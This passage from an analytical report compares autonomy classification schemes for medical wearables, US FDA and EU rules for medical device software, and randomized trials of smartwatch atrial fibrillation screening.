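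*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) sorts registered trials into four levels. Level 1 software runs silently and does not influence care. Level 2 software advises, and Level 3 software is embedded in the workflow, for example by reordering a clinician's list of patients or setting off a care pathway. Level 4 software changes treatment without a human review of each change. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 mixes independence with integration, because a tool can be embedded in a hospital's systems and still leave every decision to a doctor.

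The same label can mean different things on different scales. Ragusa and colleagues use A2 to mean that a human must authorize or supervise the action. Rokach uses it for AI whose output triggers a clinical action with no mandatory human review. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses another scale, from A0 to A3, in which A0 software suggests, A1 software drafts for sign-off, and A2 software carries out bounded actions but needs explicit authorization for sensitive steps. A contract that specifies "A2" without naming the scale therefore leaves unclear whether a human must approve the action.

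### The billing taxonomy: CPT Appendix S

In the United States, one classification affects how insurers pay for software. It appears in Appendix S of Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the American Medical Association (AMA) codes that public and private insurers use to track and pay for medical services. Appendix S sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides autonomous software into Levels I to III. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain that CPT codes describe physicians' work, so the AMA needed terms for the work of machines in relation to it. They warn that complicated software output can increase a physician's work instead of reducing it.

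The AMA's editorial panel accepted the appendix in September 2021, when the code set contained one code classified as AI. The panel has since accepted 43 such codes, for code years 2021 through 2028, in fields that include insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The appendix deliberately leaves "AI" undefined and covers expert systems as well as machine learning, so a system as simple as a threshold and a timer can qualify.

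In May 2026, the panel accepted a revision that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. The table compares the wording in AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) with the revised text in AMA's *CPT Appendix S*. "Physician" includes other qualified health professionals.

| Category | Earlier wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analyzing it | Provides relevant data without deriving a parameter, such as a score or classification |
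| Augmentative | Analyzes or quantifies data, which a physician must interpret and report on | Produces a parameter different in kind from the input, such as a risk score, without interpreting it |
| Autonomous, Level I | Offers conclusions and options that a physician must act on | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician implements or rejects |
| Autonomous, Level II | Initiates options with an alert or a chance to override, and may need a physician to implement them | Recommends treatment and leaves a reasonable opportunity to stop the impending action before it happens |
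| Autonomous, Level III | Initiates treatment, which a physician must take the initiative to contest | Initiates treatment, which continues unless a physician intervenes, with physician oversight and review |

For wearables, the most important change is at Level II. The earlier wording left unclear whether the override came before or after the action, and it allowed for systems that still needed a physician to implement the decision. Frank and colleagues were also slightly inconsistent, since their text describes Level II software as initiating options but their summary table marks only Level III as acting. The revised wording places the opportunity to stop before the action, so Level II now roughly means that the system acts unless someone stops it. It doesn't specify a minimum time or who must have the opportunity. A person with severe hypoglycemia could not use a 60-second window that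 might be reasonable for a clinician at a desk.

At Level III, the revision adds a continuing duty for a physician to review performance, typically over many interventions, to see whether treatment is meeting its goals. This suits insulin pumps, since a clinician can review two weeks of glucose data but can't check a dose every five minutes.

The AMA also replaced "machine" with "software output(s)" and required stronger grounds for calling an output augmentative. If no comparable measure is in clinical use, developers should validate the new measure for its effect on patient management. That effect is close to clinical utility, which Goldsack and colleagues distinguish from validation.

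Some boundaries between categories are now harder to find. The 2025 edition gives an algorithmic ECG assessment of the risk of cardiac dysfunction as an example of assistive software. Under the revision, a risk score is augmentative, but assistive output may include terms such as "risk for" or "suggestive of". The earlier text also gave the likelihood of a disease process as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but "likelihood of" is now among the assistive terms. A manufacturer might therefore change a product's category by rewording its on-screen text. The AMA is also slightly inconsistent in its use of "automatically", which it defines as referring only to how the algorithm derives its parameters but then uses to describe how Level III software initiates treatment.

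The sharpest criticism comes from Discoveries in Health Policy, a blog by a physician who works in strategy consulting. *Some Thoughts on the Revisions to AMA Appendix S for Software-Intensive Services* (2026), written before the revision, argued that three adjectives had to cover detection, the calculation of parameters, interpretation, physician involvement and machine-initiated actions. It proposed having several experts independently sort 20 or 30 products, and predicted low agreement, but acknowledged that there were no data. *AMA's Appendix S* (2026), published in September, makes the same objection to the revised text. It recommends neutral Classes I to III with mutually exclusive rules, a separate description of human control, and a test of the classes before publication.

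The objection that the classification mixes axes is sound, as the glucose query shows. Suppose "below 70 for 15 minutes" triggers a call for help after a countdown. The output looks assistive because it is little more than a measurement compared with a threshold. But the software will act unless somebody stops it, which makes it Level II. "Assistive" and "augmentative" describe the output, while Levels I to III mostly describe who starts the action, so a simple query that triggers a powerful response ranks low on one axis and high on the other.

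In the AMA's favor, the revision drew on more than four years of real applications, and the 43 accepted codes show that a panel can work with the categories. They don't show that two reviewers working separately would reach the same answer. The prediction of low agreement is also untested, and an inexpensive experiment would settle the question. Ragusa and colleagues report substantial agreement between their two reviewers (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.82), but only on which papers to include, not on the A-levels they assigned.

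### Four functions under seven schemes

Small details affect the level, so the four functions need exact descriptions:

- An irregular-rhythm notification tells the wearer of a watch that their pulse suggests possible atrial fibrillation and advises them to see a doctor.
- A chest patch sends heart and breathing rates to a clinic and flags any trend outside limits that a clinician set.
- An emergency call follows a low-glucose detection. The phone sounds an alarm for sixty seconds and then calls for an ambulance unless somebody cancels.
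- An insulin pump adjusts delivery from its own sensor readings within set limits. If the sensor fails, it sounds an alarm and returns to a preset rate.

The entries below come from applying the published definitions to these descriptions, and several are judgment calls.

| Scheme | Rhythm notification | Chest patch | Call with countdown | Self-adjusting pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman and colleagues | Clinical decision support | Data presentation | Conditional automation | Conditional automation |
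| Macquarie University | Autonomous information | Assistive | Autonomous decision | Autonomous decision |
| Festor and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Ragusa and colleagues | A1 | A1 | A3 | A3 |
| Rokach | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Ye and colleagues | L2 | L1 | No level | No level |
| AMA, revised | Augmentative | Assistive | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous, Level III |

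The rhythm notification and the chest patch are both advisory, and they have equal levels on the scales of Festor, Ragusa and Rokach because a human decides what happens next. The other schemes rate them differently because naming a possible disease takes more interpretation than flagging a number outside its limits. The AMA entry for the notification is the least certain in the table. "Possible atrial fibrillation" is a classification, so the output is augmentative, but "suggestive of atrial fibrillation" might count as assistive. If the watch recommended a specific treatment, the function would move to autonomous Level I.

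The Macquarie entries depend on how the clinic uses the output. If a cardiologist rereads every recording, the notification is assistive. If the clinic relies on the patch's flags without looking at the trend, the patch supplies autonomous information. These classes also assume that a clinician receives the output. A watch wearer usually can't interpret a heart recording, so the human who "decides" after a rhythm notification has much less basis for the decision than the table implies.

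The disagreement over the emergency call is about what counts as an action. If summoning an ambulance is a care-relevant action, the call is A3 on Ragusa and colleagues' scale, because silence does not count as confirmation. But one could argue that the call only alerts other people, who then decide on treatment, which would make it A1. Rokach's Level 4 requires a change to something like an infusion rate or a ventilator setting, so the call stays at Level 3 no matter how independently the phone places it.

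Festor's Level 3 assumes that a human is available as backup. An awake wearer meets that assumption because they can cancel the call during the sixty-second countdown. If the wearer is unconscious and alone, which is the situation the designers built the call for, nobody can cancel it, and the phone is effectively at Level 4 during the countdown. A fixed level can't represent this because the availability of a human changes during the night while the software stays the same.

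The pump reaches the top level in the schemes of Ragusa, Rokach and the AMA, but not in those of Festor or Bitterman, who reserve their highest levels for systems with no backup or no restriction on setting. This difference explains how the clinicians GAO interviewed could decline to call such pumps fully autonomous even though they meet the AMA's definition of its highest level of autonomy. A pump could also reasonably be classified under Bitterman's "high automation" if nobody is expected to stand by. Ye and colleagues' scheme has no level for the pump or the call because it requires a person to review even the most advanced model's actions before they take effect.

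### Where systems sit

Among the 93 systems that Ragusa and colleagues reviewed, 4 were at A0, 67 (72 percent) at A1, 14 at A2 and 8 at A3. Levels A2 and A3 were more common among systems with a physical robot (9 of 16, or 56 percent) than among the others (13 of 77, or 17 percent). The share of systems at A2 or A3 fell from 26 percent of those published in 2018–2020 to 14 percent in 2021–2023, then rose to 27 percent in 2024–2026, so the review shows no steady trend toward greater autonomy.

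The four systems in sustained use were all at A1. They monitored cancer patients' symptoms, residents of assisted-living communities, people with chronic heart failure, and lung function at home after a transplant. Real users tested only seven systems at A2 or A3. One of these was a humanoid robot that gave children feedback on managing their diabetes.

The review's searches seem to have missed insulin pumps. A self-adjusting pump in ordinary home use would be at level A3 and in sustained deployment, and Ragusa and colleagues found no examples of that combination. Their conclusion that "mature agentic care has not yet emerged" is therefore fair for remote-care platforms but does not hold for wearable devices in general.

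Rokach identified 8,532 AI-related trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, up to the end of April 2026. About 59 percent were still testing algorithms on old data or running them silently, with no effect on care. Only 184 trials, or 2 percent, were at Level 4, and either 125 or 130 of these involved closed-loop insulin (the paper gives both figures). About ten each involved anesthesia and breathing support, and fewer involved blood-pressure drugs and nerve or brain stimulation.

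Rokach attributes this concentration to closed loops needing a stable signal to respond to, such as glucose, oxygen saturation or depth of anesthesia. This is plausible, and it suggests that most wearable queries are poor candidates for Level 4, since no drug can be adjusted minute by minute against the risk of a migraine, for example. The most independent system in the registry is a non-wearable learning algorithm that controls sedation during surgical abortion, in a randomized comparison with experienced anesthesiologists.

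Rokach also sorted the trials by how mature the technology was. The highest stage, semi-autonomous operation, requires a Level 4 system, but only 6 of the 184 Level 4 trials received that label. Rokach attributes the mismatch to inconsistent wording in the registry and considers 184 the more reliable figure. That is probably right, because closed-loop insulin trials alone far outnumber 6. But a language model assigned both labels from the same descriptions, so the mismatch also suggests that its classifications are noisy.

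The 184 also calls for caution because Rokach's Level 2, which is supposed to leave clinicians in full control, includes the A2 subgroup, whose output triggers action without mandatory review. Some trials of software that acts by itself may therefore be classified as Level 2. Trial counts also do not show how many devices are in use, since one pump can be the subject of dozens of trials. Software that acts without approval is rare in both collections of research, but thousands of people may wear a product that appears in only a handful of studies.

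### Questions to ask about a function

An autonomy level means little unless the reader knows which scheme it comes from, so some researchers prefer to describe the system instead. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting clinical robots on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow proceeds without human input, and who sets goals, approves, overrides and remains accountable. For a function that starts with a pattern query, answering five questions in order gives most of the same information.

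1. Who receives the output? The answer should name a person or a staffed role, and state whether they can understand the output and are likely to be awake. "The clinic" is not enough if nobody reads the dashboard on Sundays.

2. Who starts the action? An easy way to find out is to suppose that everybody does nothing. If nothing then happens, the function is advisory. If treatment changes or a call goes out, the software starts the action, however many people received a message about it.

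3. How long is there to stop it? The time should run from when a person could realistically notice, and not from the detection. A sixty-second countdown leaves perhaps twenty seconds to somebody who takes forty to wake up. It also matters whether stopping late still helps. A family can send an ambulance away, but nobody can take back insulin that the pump has already delivered.

4. What limits bind it? These include the largest dose, the longest suspension, the number of repeats, and the patients and sensors covered by the validation. A pump that can only reduce insulin has very different risks from one that can also add it, yet both would be at Level III for the AMA and A3 for Ragusa and colleagues. Somebody also has to know who can change the limits, and whether a software update can.

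5. Who takes over? The answer should cover a failed sensor, a flat battery and a reading that is wrong but looks normal. A fallback may handle the first two without help, while a misleading reading needs a person with a finger-prick meter.

For the emergency call, the answers depend heavily on who lives with the wearer. If the wearer lives with a partner, the partner hears the alarm, has most of a minute to cancel, and can test the wearer's blood and give sugar before the ambulance arrives. If the wearer lives alone and has lost consciousness, nobody hears the alarm or can stop the call. The first person able to take over is the ambulance dispatcher, who knows only what the phone transmits. The software is the same in both households and has the same level under every scheme in the table.

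## Finding which medical device rules apply

In the United States, whether software is legally a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do, what data it takes in and who uses it. European law also starts from intended use, then classifies devices largely by how much harm a wrong result could cause. A manufacturer cannot tell from an autonomy level whether its software is legally a medical device.

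### The four criteria in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device. FDA explains how it reads the Act in its decision support guidance, which it reissued on January 29, 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows manufacturers which products the agency intends to regulate. Software escapes only if it meets all four criteria:

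1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a medical sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a recorded diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

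Software that searches a medical sensor's signal for patterns fails the first criterion, because FDA counts a glucose monitor's repeated readings as a pattern. But FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, so software that reads laboratory glucose results and a diagnosis of prediabetes from the record, then lists next steps for a clinician, can stay outside device regulation. Software that checks a glucose monitor's output every 30 minutes for possible hypoglycemia and notifies the clinician is a device.

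Both products are advisory. Connecting the second one to an insulin pump would make it far more autonomous, but it was already a medical device when it could only send a message.

FDA treats sampling frequency as a continuum from one sample to continuous sampling. It gives no cut-off in readings per day, but its examples suggest roughly where the line falls. Hourly oxygen and heart rate readings count as a pattern, as do five successive intervals between heartbeats, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. But for software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily wearable readings, FDA cites only the third and fourth criteria as unmet, and it tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it doesn't mention. A manufacturer could perhaps meet the first criterion by using daily summaries, but the product would still be a device because it gives a specific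 prediction for an urgent decision.

Whether the rules apply also depends on the purpose of the measurement. FDA does not consider a step counter a medical device if it is not marketed for a medical purpose. Software can use a lung patient's average daily steps to list follow-up options for a clinician and remain unregulated, provided the clinician can see how it arrived at the list. Faruq and Deoras (2026) point out in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the Act has a separate exclusion for software that only transfers, stores or displays data. A dashboard that only shows heart rates from a chest patch might qualify, but software that flags a worrying trend would not, because it analyzes the signal.

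### Software for patients and urgent decisions

The third criterion covers only recommendations to health professionals. Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device, even if it uses no sensor. One of FDA's examples is an app that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from what the patient reports about food, blood glucose and planned activity. FDA doesn't review every such app, since under other policies it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. FDA can reverse this choice, called *enforcement discretion*, more easily than Congress can change a statute.

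FDA considers urgency under the fourth criterion. If a decision is critical and time-sensitive, FDA assumes that the professional won't have time to check the reasoning behind a recommendation. It also expects time pressure to increase automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore fall outside FDA's oversight, but not if it predicts an attack in the next 24 hours.

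Earlier guidance also considered urgency under the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras, who work at FDA, explain that the agency removed it from the third criterion and kept it under the fourth. Another change in 2026 covers software that gives a single recommendation where FDA would normally expect a list of options. FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Neither change makes much difference for wearables, because software that queries a medical signal already fails the first criterion.

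Once software qualifies as a medical device, FDA places it in one of three classes by risk. Many products in the lowest class need no review before sale. Most in the middle class go through 510(k) review, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Products in the highest class generally need full premarket approval. Autonomy can matter at this stage because a new function may bring new risks and require more evidence. Some later software changes also need their own review.

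### Which wearables escape review

The wellness exemption comes from a second document, *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, which FDA revised on January 6, 2026. If a product is low-risk and its maker intends it only for general wellness, FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device or whether it meets the requirements that apply before and after sale. The revision extends the policy to wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and heart rate variability. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the sensor must be noninvasive, and the product can't pose a safety risk or substitute for an authorized device.

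FDA's policy has changed most clearly on blood pressure. In mid-2025, FDA called blood pressure estimates a medical function because of their close link to hypertension, and sent a warning letter on the subject, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). Under the new policy, a wearable can show blood pressure next to sleep data if the use is strictly for wellness. On June 17, 2026, FDA closed its warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, without further enforcement. In *FDA Closeout Letter Suggests Relaxing Stance On Wearables*, Forman, Wiesner and Habtemariam (2026) call this the first glimpse of how the agency will apply the policy.

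The exemption doesn't cover the glucose sensors described so far, even those sold without a prescription, because their probes pierce the skin. The first over-the-counter glucose monitor for children needed FDA clearance like other glucose monitors, and received it in June 2026 for people aged two and older who don't use insulin (FDA, 2026).

A wellness product may also notify its wearer when a reading falls outside the range suited to wellness use, and suggest that seeing a health professional may be helpful. The message can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment, and the product can't send continuing alerts to manage a condition. Any of these would give the product a medical purpose. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* explains to researchers that oversight depends much more on a product's intended use and claims than on the physical object.

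### One wristband, three changes

Suppose a company sells a wristband that measures the pulse with light. Each morning the wristband shows wearers their resting pulse and hours of sleep, to help them plan exercise. The company then makes three changes, one after another.

| Version | What the wristband does | Likely US status | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shows resting pulse and sleep | Wellness product | No alert |
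| Change 1 | Adds "Your pulse was outside your usual range. You may wish to consult a health professional." | Wellness product | Advisory |
| Change 2 | Rewords the message to "Your pulse suggests a possible infection." | Device | Advisory |
| Change 3 | Calls an ambulance after a sixty-second countdown if the pulse stays very high at rest | Device, with more risk | Action unless stopped |

The first change adds a function, but the wristband probably stays exempt as long as the message remains occasional and general. The second change makes the wristband a medical device because the message names a disease, even though the sensor, the query and the autonomy level stay the same. The company would then have to show that a raised pulse indicates infection in people who wear the wristband.

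The third change increases autonomy the most, but the legal category stays the same because the wristband is already a medical device. The company does have to address different risks, such as false calls and a wearer who can't reach the cancel button. It also couldn't skip the second change and add the call under vague wellness wording, because calling an ambulance in response to a pulse reading is a medical use regardless of the wording on the screen.

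### Devices that reach patients before authorization

Since January 2026, FDA has also run a pilot that lets some devices reach patients before it has authorized them. The pilot, described in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare model that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. A manufacturer asks FDA not to enforce certain requirements while its device is in use under ACCESS. These can include authorization before sale and the rules on informed consent and ethics review for studies of unapproved devices.

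The main conditions are:

- The manufacturer has its base in the United States and has a finished product.
- Patients use the device as part of outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
- The device treats or manages one of the listed conditions, which include diabetes, hypertension, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety.
- It does not present a potential for serious risk to health, safety or welfare.
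- The manufacturer collects and reports data on real-world performance, and eventually applies for authorization.

FDA expects to pick up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan and regular reports on harms and progress, for example every six months. The device still needs ordinary authorization for use outside ACCESS.

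In July 2026, FDA (2026) named the glucose sensor company Dexcom as the first participant. Dexcom's program gives patients and clinicians glucose data, tailored guidance and "AI insights", and is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The announcement mentions no automatic treatment. A second participant, Limbic, planned to begin offering telephone therapy sessions on August 27, in which an AI voice agent talks to the patient. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over.

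The limit on serious risk probably excludes the most autonomous wearables, such as a pump that adjusts insulin and could cause severe hypoglycemia. But the pilot has no explicit cap on autonomy. Limbic's voice agent conducts whole sessions between a patient's contacts with a clinician. It doesn't prescribe anything, but it is much more autonomous than a glucose alert.

### The European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation 2017/745) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. It does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being. The MDR has no equivalent of the US exclusion for recommendations that a professional can check, so the same rules apply to software that advises doctors and software that advises patients.

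Devices fall into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. From Class IIa upward, an independent organization called a *notified body* must assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation before the product goes on sale. Rule 11 of the MDR places software in Class IIa if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors body processes is also Class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.

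Rule 22 is more specific about automation. It puts a treatment device in Class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. The rules classify the four functions compared earlier roughly as follows, though a notified body might disagree with some of these classifications.

| Function | Likely MDR class | Reason |
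|---|---|---|
| Irregular-rhythm notification | IIa or IIb | Informs a diagnosis, and a missed rhythm problem can lead to a stroke |
| Chest patch with flagged trends | IIa or IIb | Depends on whether it monitors patients in immediate danger |
| Emergency call after a low-glucose detection | IIb or III | A missed severe low can kill |
| Self-adjusting insulin pump | III | Closed-loop treatment under Rule 22 |

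The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. AI in a medical device is *high-risk* if the device needs assessment by a notified body, which generally means Class IIa or higher. The manufacturer must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design the system for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. A hospital that uses the system must assign the oversight to competent people. A patient using a device privately at home has no such duty, so the design has to provide most of the protection while the patient sleeps.

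These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to August 2, 2028. The European Commission had also proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements and regulate their AI mainly through device law. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text of both laws before planning around the 2028 date. The MDR already applies, and separate legislation covers liability for defective products.

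The AI Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Software that uses a glucose threshold and a timer would probably not count as AI. A pump that runs on such fixed rules could be in the highest device class while its manufacturer has no duties under the AI Act for it, whereas a neural network that only sends rhythm notifications would be high-risk under the Act.

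### The case for lighter rules

FDA commissioner Marty Makary has defended the lighter approach as what a regulator can realistically do. He said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He wants FDA to promote such products and guard against major safety concerns. There is also a good scientific argument for early use, since a trial in a clinic can't reproduce months of wear during sleep and exercise, sometimes with a loose wristband.

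How much FDA has relaxed its rules is open to dispute. Honigman argues in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the January documents add some flexibility but are not wholesale revisions. This seems right for decision support based on medical sensors, where almost nothing changed, but the change was substantial for wristbands that measure blood pressure.

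Critics of the pilot are mainly concerned that companies largely define their own safety boundaries, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondhand account on a health technology site. FDA's own description partly supports them, because manufacturers propose the performance goals and the plan for reducing risks, but FDA chooses the participants and can turn down a weak plan. The quality of the evidence may be a bigger problem. FDA's list of helpful information doesn't include a comparison group, and without one it is hard to tell whether patients improved because of the device or would have improved anyway.

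The wellness exemption seems riskier in this respect than the pilot, even though its products do less. A pilot participant has to report harms and eventually submit its data. The maker of an exempt wristband doesn't have to show FDA that its blood pressure readings are accurate, and a person with hypertension may well skip a pill after a reassuring reading, even if the label says the device is only for wellness. The limits on wording don't prevent this, and they encourage vague messages, since "outside your usual range" avoids review even though "possible infection" might be more useful to the wearer.

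However, review before sale doesn't prevent every failure. Abbott's recalled FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors were regulated devices, yet their false low readings were associated with hundreds of serious injuries. Lighter review is easiest to defend for advisory functions whose errors someone can notice and correct, and only if the maker must report what happens after sale. The pilot roughly meets these conditions, but the wellness policy doesn't require that reporting.

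### Do the rules regulate autonomy itself?

Under US law, whether wearable software is a medical device depends mostly on its intended use, the type of data and the user, not on its autonomy. Autonomy matters indirectly in two of the criteria for exempting clinical decision support. FDA considers the level of automation when it assesses whether a professional can review a recommendation, and software that directs care instead of offering options fails the third criterion. Neither test matters for software that queries a medical signal, because it has already failed an earlier criterion. Once a product is a device, autonomy matters only through the risk it creates.

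FDA has begun to consider a more direct approach for generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA asks for views on how to assess the risk of such devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the paper's two axes for assessing risk. One runs from giving information to acting fully autonomously, and the other measures how serious the consequences of an error would be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an output. It also raises the problem that tools that escalate care can be unsafe if they call for help too often or too rarely.

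The two axes would separate independence from harm, which most published autonomy scales fail to do. But the paper is not even draft guidance, and FDA states that it does not propose any policy change. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper. Even if FDA adopts the framework, it would cover only generative AI, so a simple threshold rule connected to an insulin pump would fall outside it.

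European law comes closer to regulating autonomy, but only for some devices. Rule 22 puts treatment devices in a higher class if they measure and treat in a closed loop, and Article 14 will require oversight of high-risk AI in proportion to its autonomy. For software that does more than advise but doesn't deliver closed-loop treatment, Rule 11 bases the class on how serious a wrong decision could be, regardless of who makes it. Software that waits for the wearer's approval before making an emergency call could therefore end up in the same class as software that makes the call without approval after sixty seconds.

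## Alerts and recommendations that a person must act on

Advisory systems send notices to the wearer or alerts to a care team, or prepare an action for somebody to approve. None of these helps the patient until somebody responds, so a trial of an advisory system tests the staff and the wearer as well as the software.

### What each message needs

The answers to Krieger's four questions about an alert (who receives it, how quickly, what confirms it and what happens next) differ for each form. The entries below are suggested starting points for designers, not a published standard.

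| | Notice to the wearer | Alert to a care team | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The finding, when it occurred, one next step, and the symptoms that call for an ambulance | The patient, the reading and its trend, the limit it crossed, signal quality, and earlier alerts | The exact change, the data and reasoning behind it, the main risk, and the case for doing nothing |
| Recipient | The wearer, and a named contact if the wearer may be too ill to respond | A role that somebody fills on every shift, with a deputy | A person with the authority to order the change |
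| Time to respond | Minutes for low glucose, days for an irregular pulse without symptoms | Minutes on a ward, up to a working day for a slow trend at home | Before the data are out of date |
| If nobody responds | The notice repeats, then goes to the named contact | The alert moves to the deputy, then to a manager | The proposal expires, care stays as it was, and the team receives a reminder |

A notice has to give the wearer something they can do. Krieger thinks an irregular-rhythm notification should usually lead to an ECG that can confirm the rhythm, not straight to treatment. A good notice might read: "Your pulse was irregular several times this afternoon. This may be atrial fibrillation. Record an ECG now and send it to your clinic this week. If you faint, have chest pain or feel weak on one side, call an ambulance."

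A care team's response time has to match what the device can do. BioButton Pro, a chest sensor that BioIntelliSense expects to sell from the first half of 2027, can notify professionals when a patient's readings leave limits set by a clinician. It collects data continuously, in hospitals and at home, but the company does not intend it for real-time monitoring or alarms. A team could reasonably use it to find patients who have got worse since the morning, but not to detect that someone has just stopped breathing.

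A prepared action might be a draft order to cut a patient's overnight insulin by 10 percent, based on two weeks of glucose readings. The draft needs an expiry date because the patient may change their diet, or another clinician may reduce the dose, before anyone acts on it.

### The early smartwatch studies

The Apple Heart Study, which Apple sponsored and launched in November 2017, was the first large test of notices to wearers. DAIC (2019) reported the preliminary results, and *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reported the full results. The watch checked the wearer's pulse with light and sent a notice after repeated irregular readings. The wearer could then have a video visit with a study doctor, who had an ECG patch mailed to the wearer.

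Of 419,297 participants, 2,161 (0.5 percent) received a notice over about four months. Only 450 of them returned a patch with usable data, and 34 percent of those patches showed atrial fibrillation. The other notices were not necessarily false, because atrial fibrillation often comes and goes and participants put the patch on an average of 13 days after the notice. When participants received another notice while wearing the patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation 84 percent of the time.

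More worrying for an advisory system, only about a fifth of the people who received a notice (450) got as far as a usable confirmatory test. Many never had the video visit. The study also had no control group, so it could not show whether receiving a notice made anyone better off. *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection* lists similar studies of Huawei and Fitbit devices that followed in 2019 and 2022.

### Randomized trials of rhythm screening

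The EQUAL trial in the Netherlands added a control group and staff to respond to alerts. Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, 2026) randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or older with a raised risk of stroke to six months with a smartwatch or to standard care. Doctors diagnosed new atrial fibrillation in 21 of the 219 people with a watch (9.6 percent) and 5 of the 218 without one (2.3 percent). The difference is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people screened.

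In the study covered by TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, participants wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day while awake and recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or the watch reported an irregular pulse. Two trained cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist. If the cardiologist confirmed a problem, the team phoned the patient, and the patient's own cardiologist decided on treatment.

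In the watch group, 57 percent of the diagnoses were in patients without symptoms, while every patient diagnosed in the control group had symptoms. Of the 37 people with at least one watch recording initially labeled as atrial fibrillation, 20 had the condition, a positive predictive value of 54 percent. A foundation provided the direct funding, but Apple loaned the watches and paid travel expenses for two of the researchers.

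A one-week ECG recording at home also detected more atrial fibrillation than usual care. *Risk-based screening for the evaluation of atrial fibrillation in general practice (R-BEAT)* studied 488 people with an average age of 75. Each person wore an ECG recorder for a week and had a period of usual care, in random order. In usual care, a health professional checked the pulse and recorded an ECG if it was irregular. The recorder detected atrial fibrillation in 32 people (6.6 percent) and usual care in 5 (1 percent).

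Most alerts for a rare condition are false, so choosing the wearers more carefully can also improve screening. *Systematic, randomized atrial fibrillation screening using detailed phenotyping* describes CONSIDERING-AF, a Swedish trial that used a machine-learning model to select people aged 65 or older for long-term ECG recording and compared this with standard care.

### More diagnoses, but fewer strokes?

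Doctors look for atrial fibrillation mainly because it can cause a stroke. Anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) reduce that risk but can cause bleeding, and a trial that counts diagnoses does not show whether patients benefited overall. EQUAL recorded two major cardiovascular events in each group, far too few to compare.

A rough calculation suggests that a trial would have to be much larger than EQUAL, which gave watches to 219 people for six months, to show whether this screening prevents strokes. The calculation assumes that 3 percent of people with untreated, screen-detected atrial fibrillation have a stroke each year, and that anticoagulants prevent two-thirds of those strokes. EQUAL's screening found the condition in an extra 7.3 percent of participants, so it would prevent 0.073 × 0.03 × 2/3, or about 0.0015 strokes per person per year. That is about one stroke a year for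 every 700 people screened.

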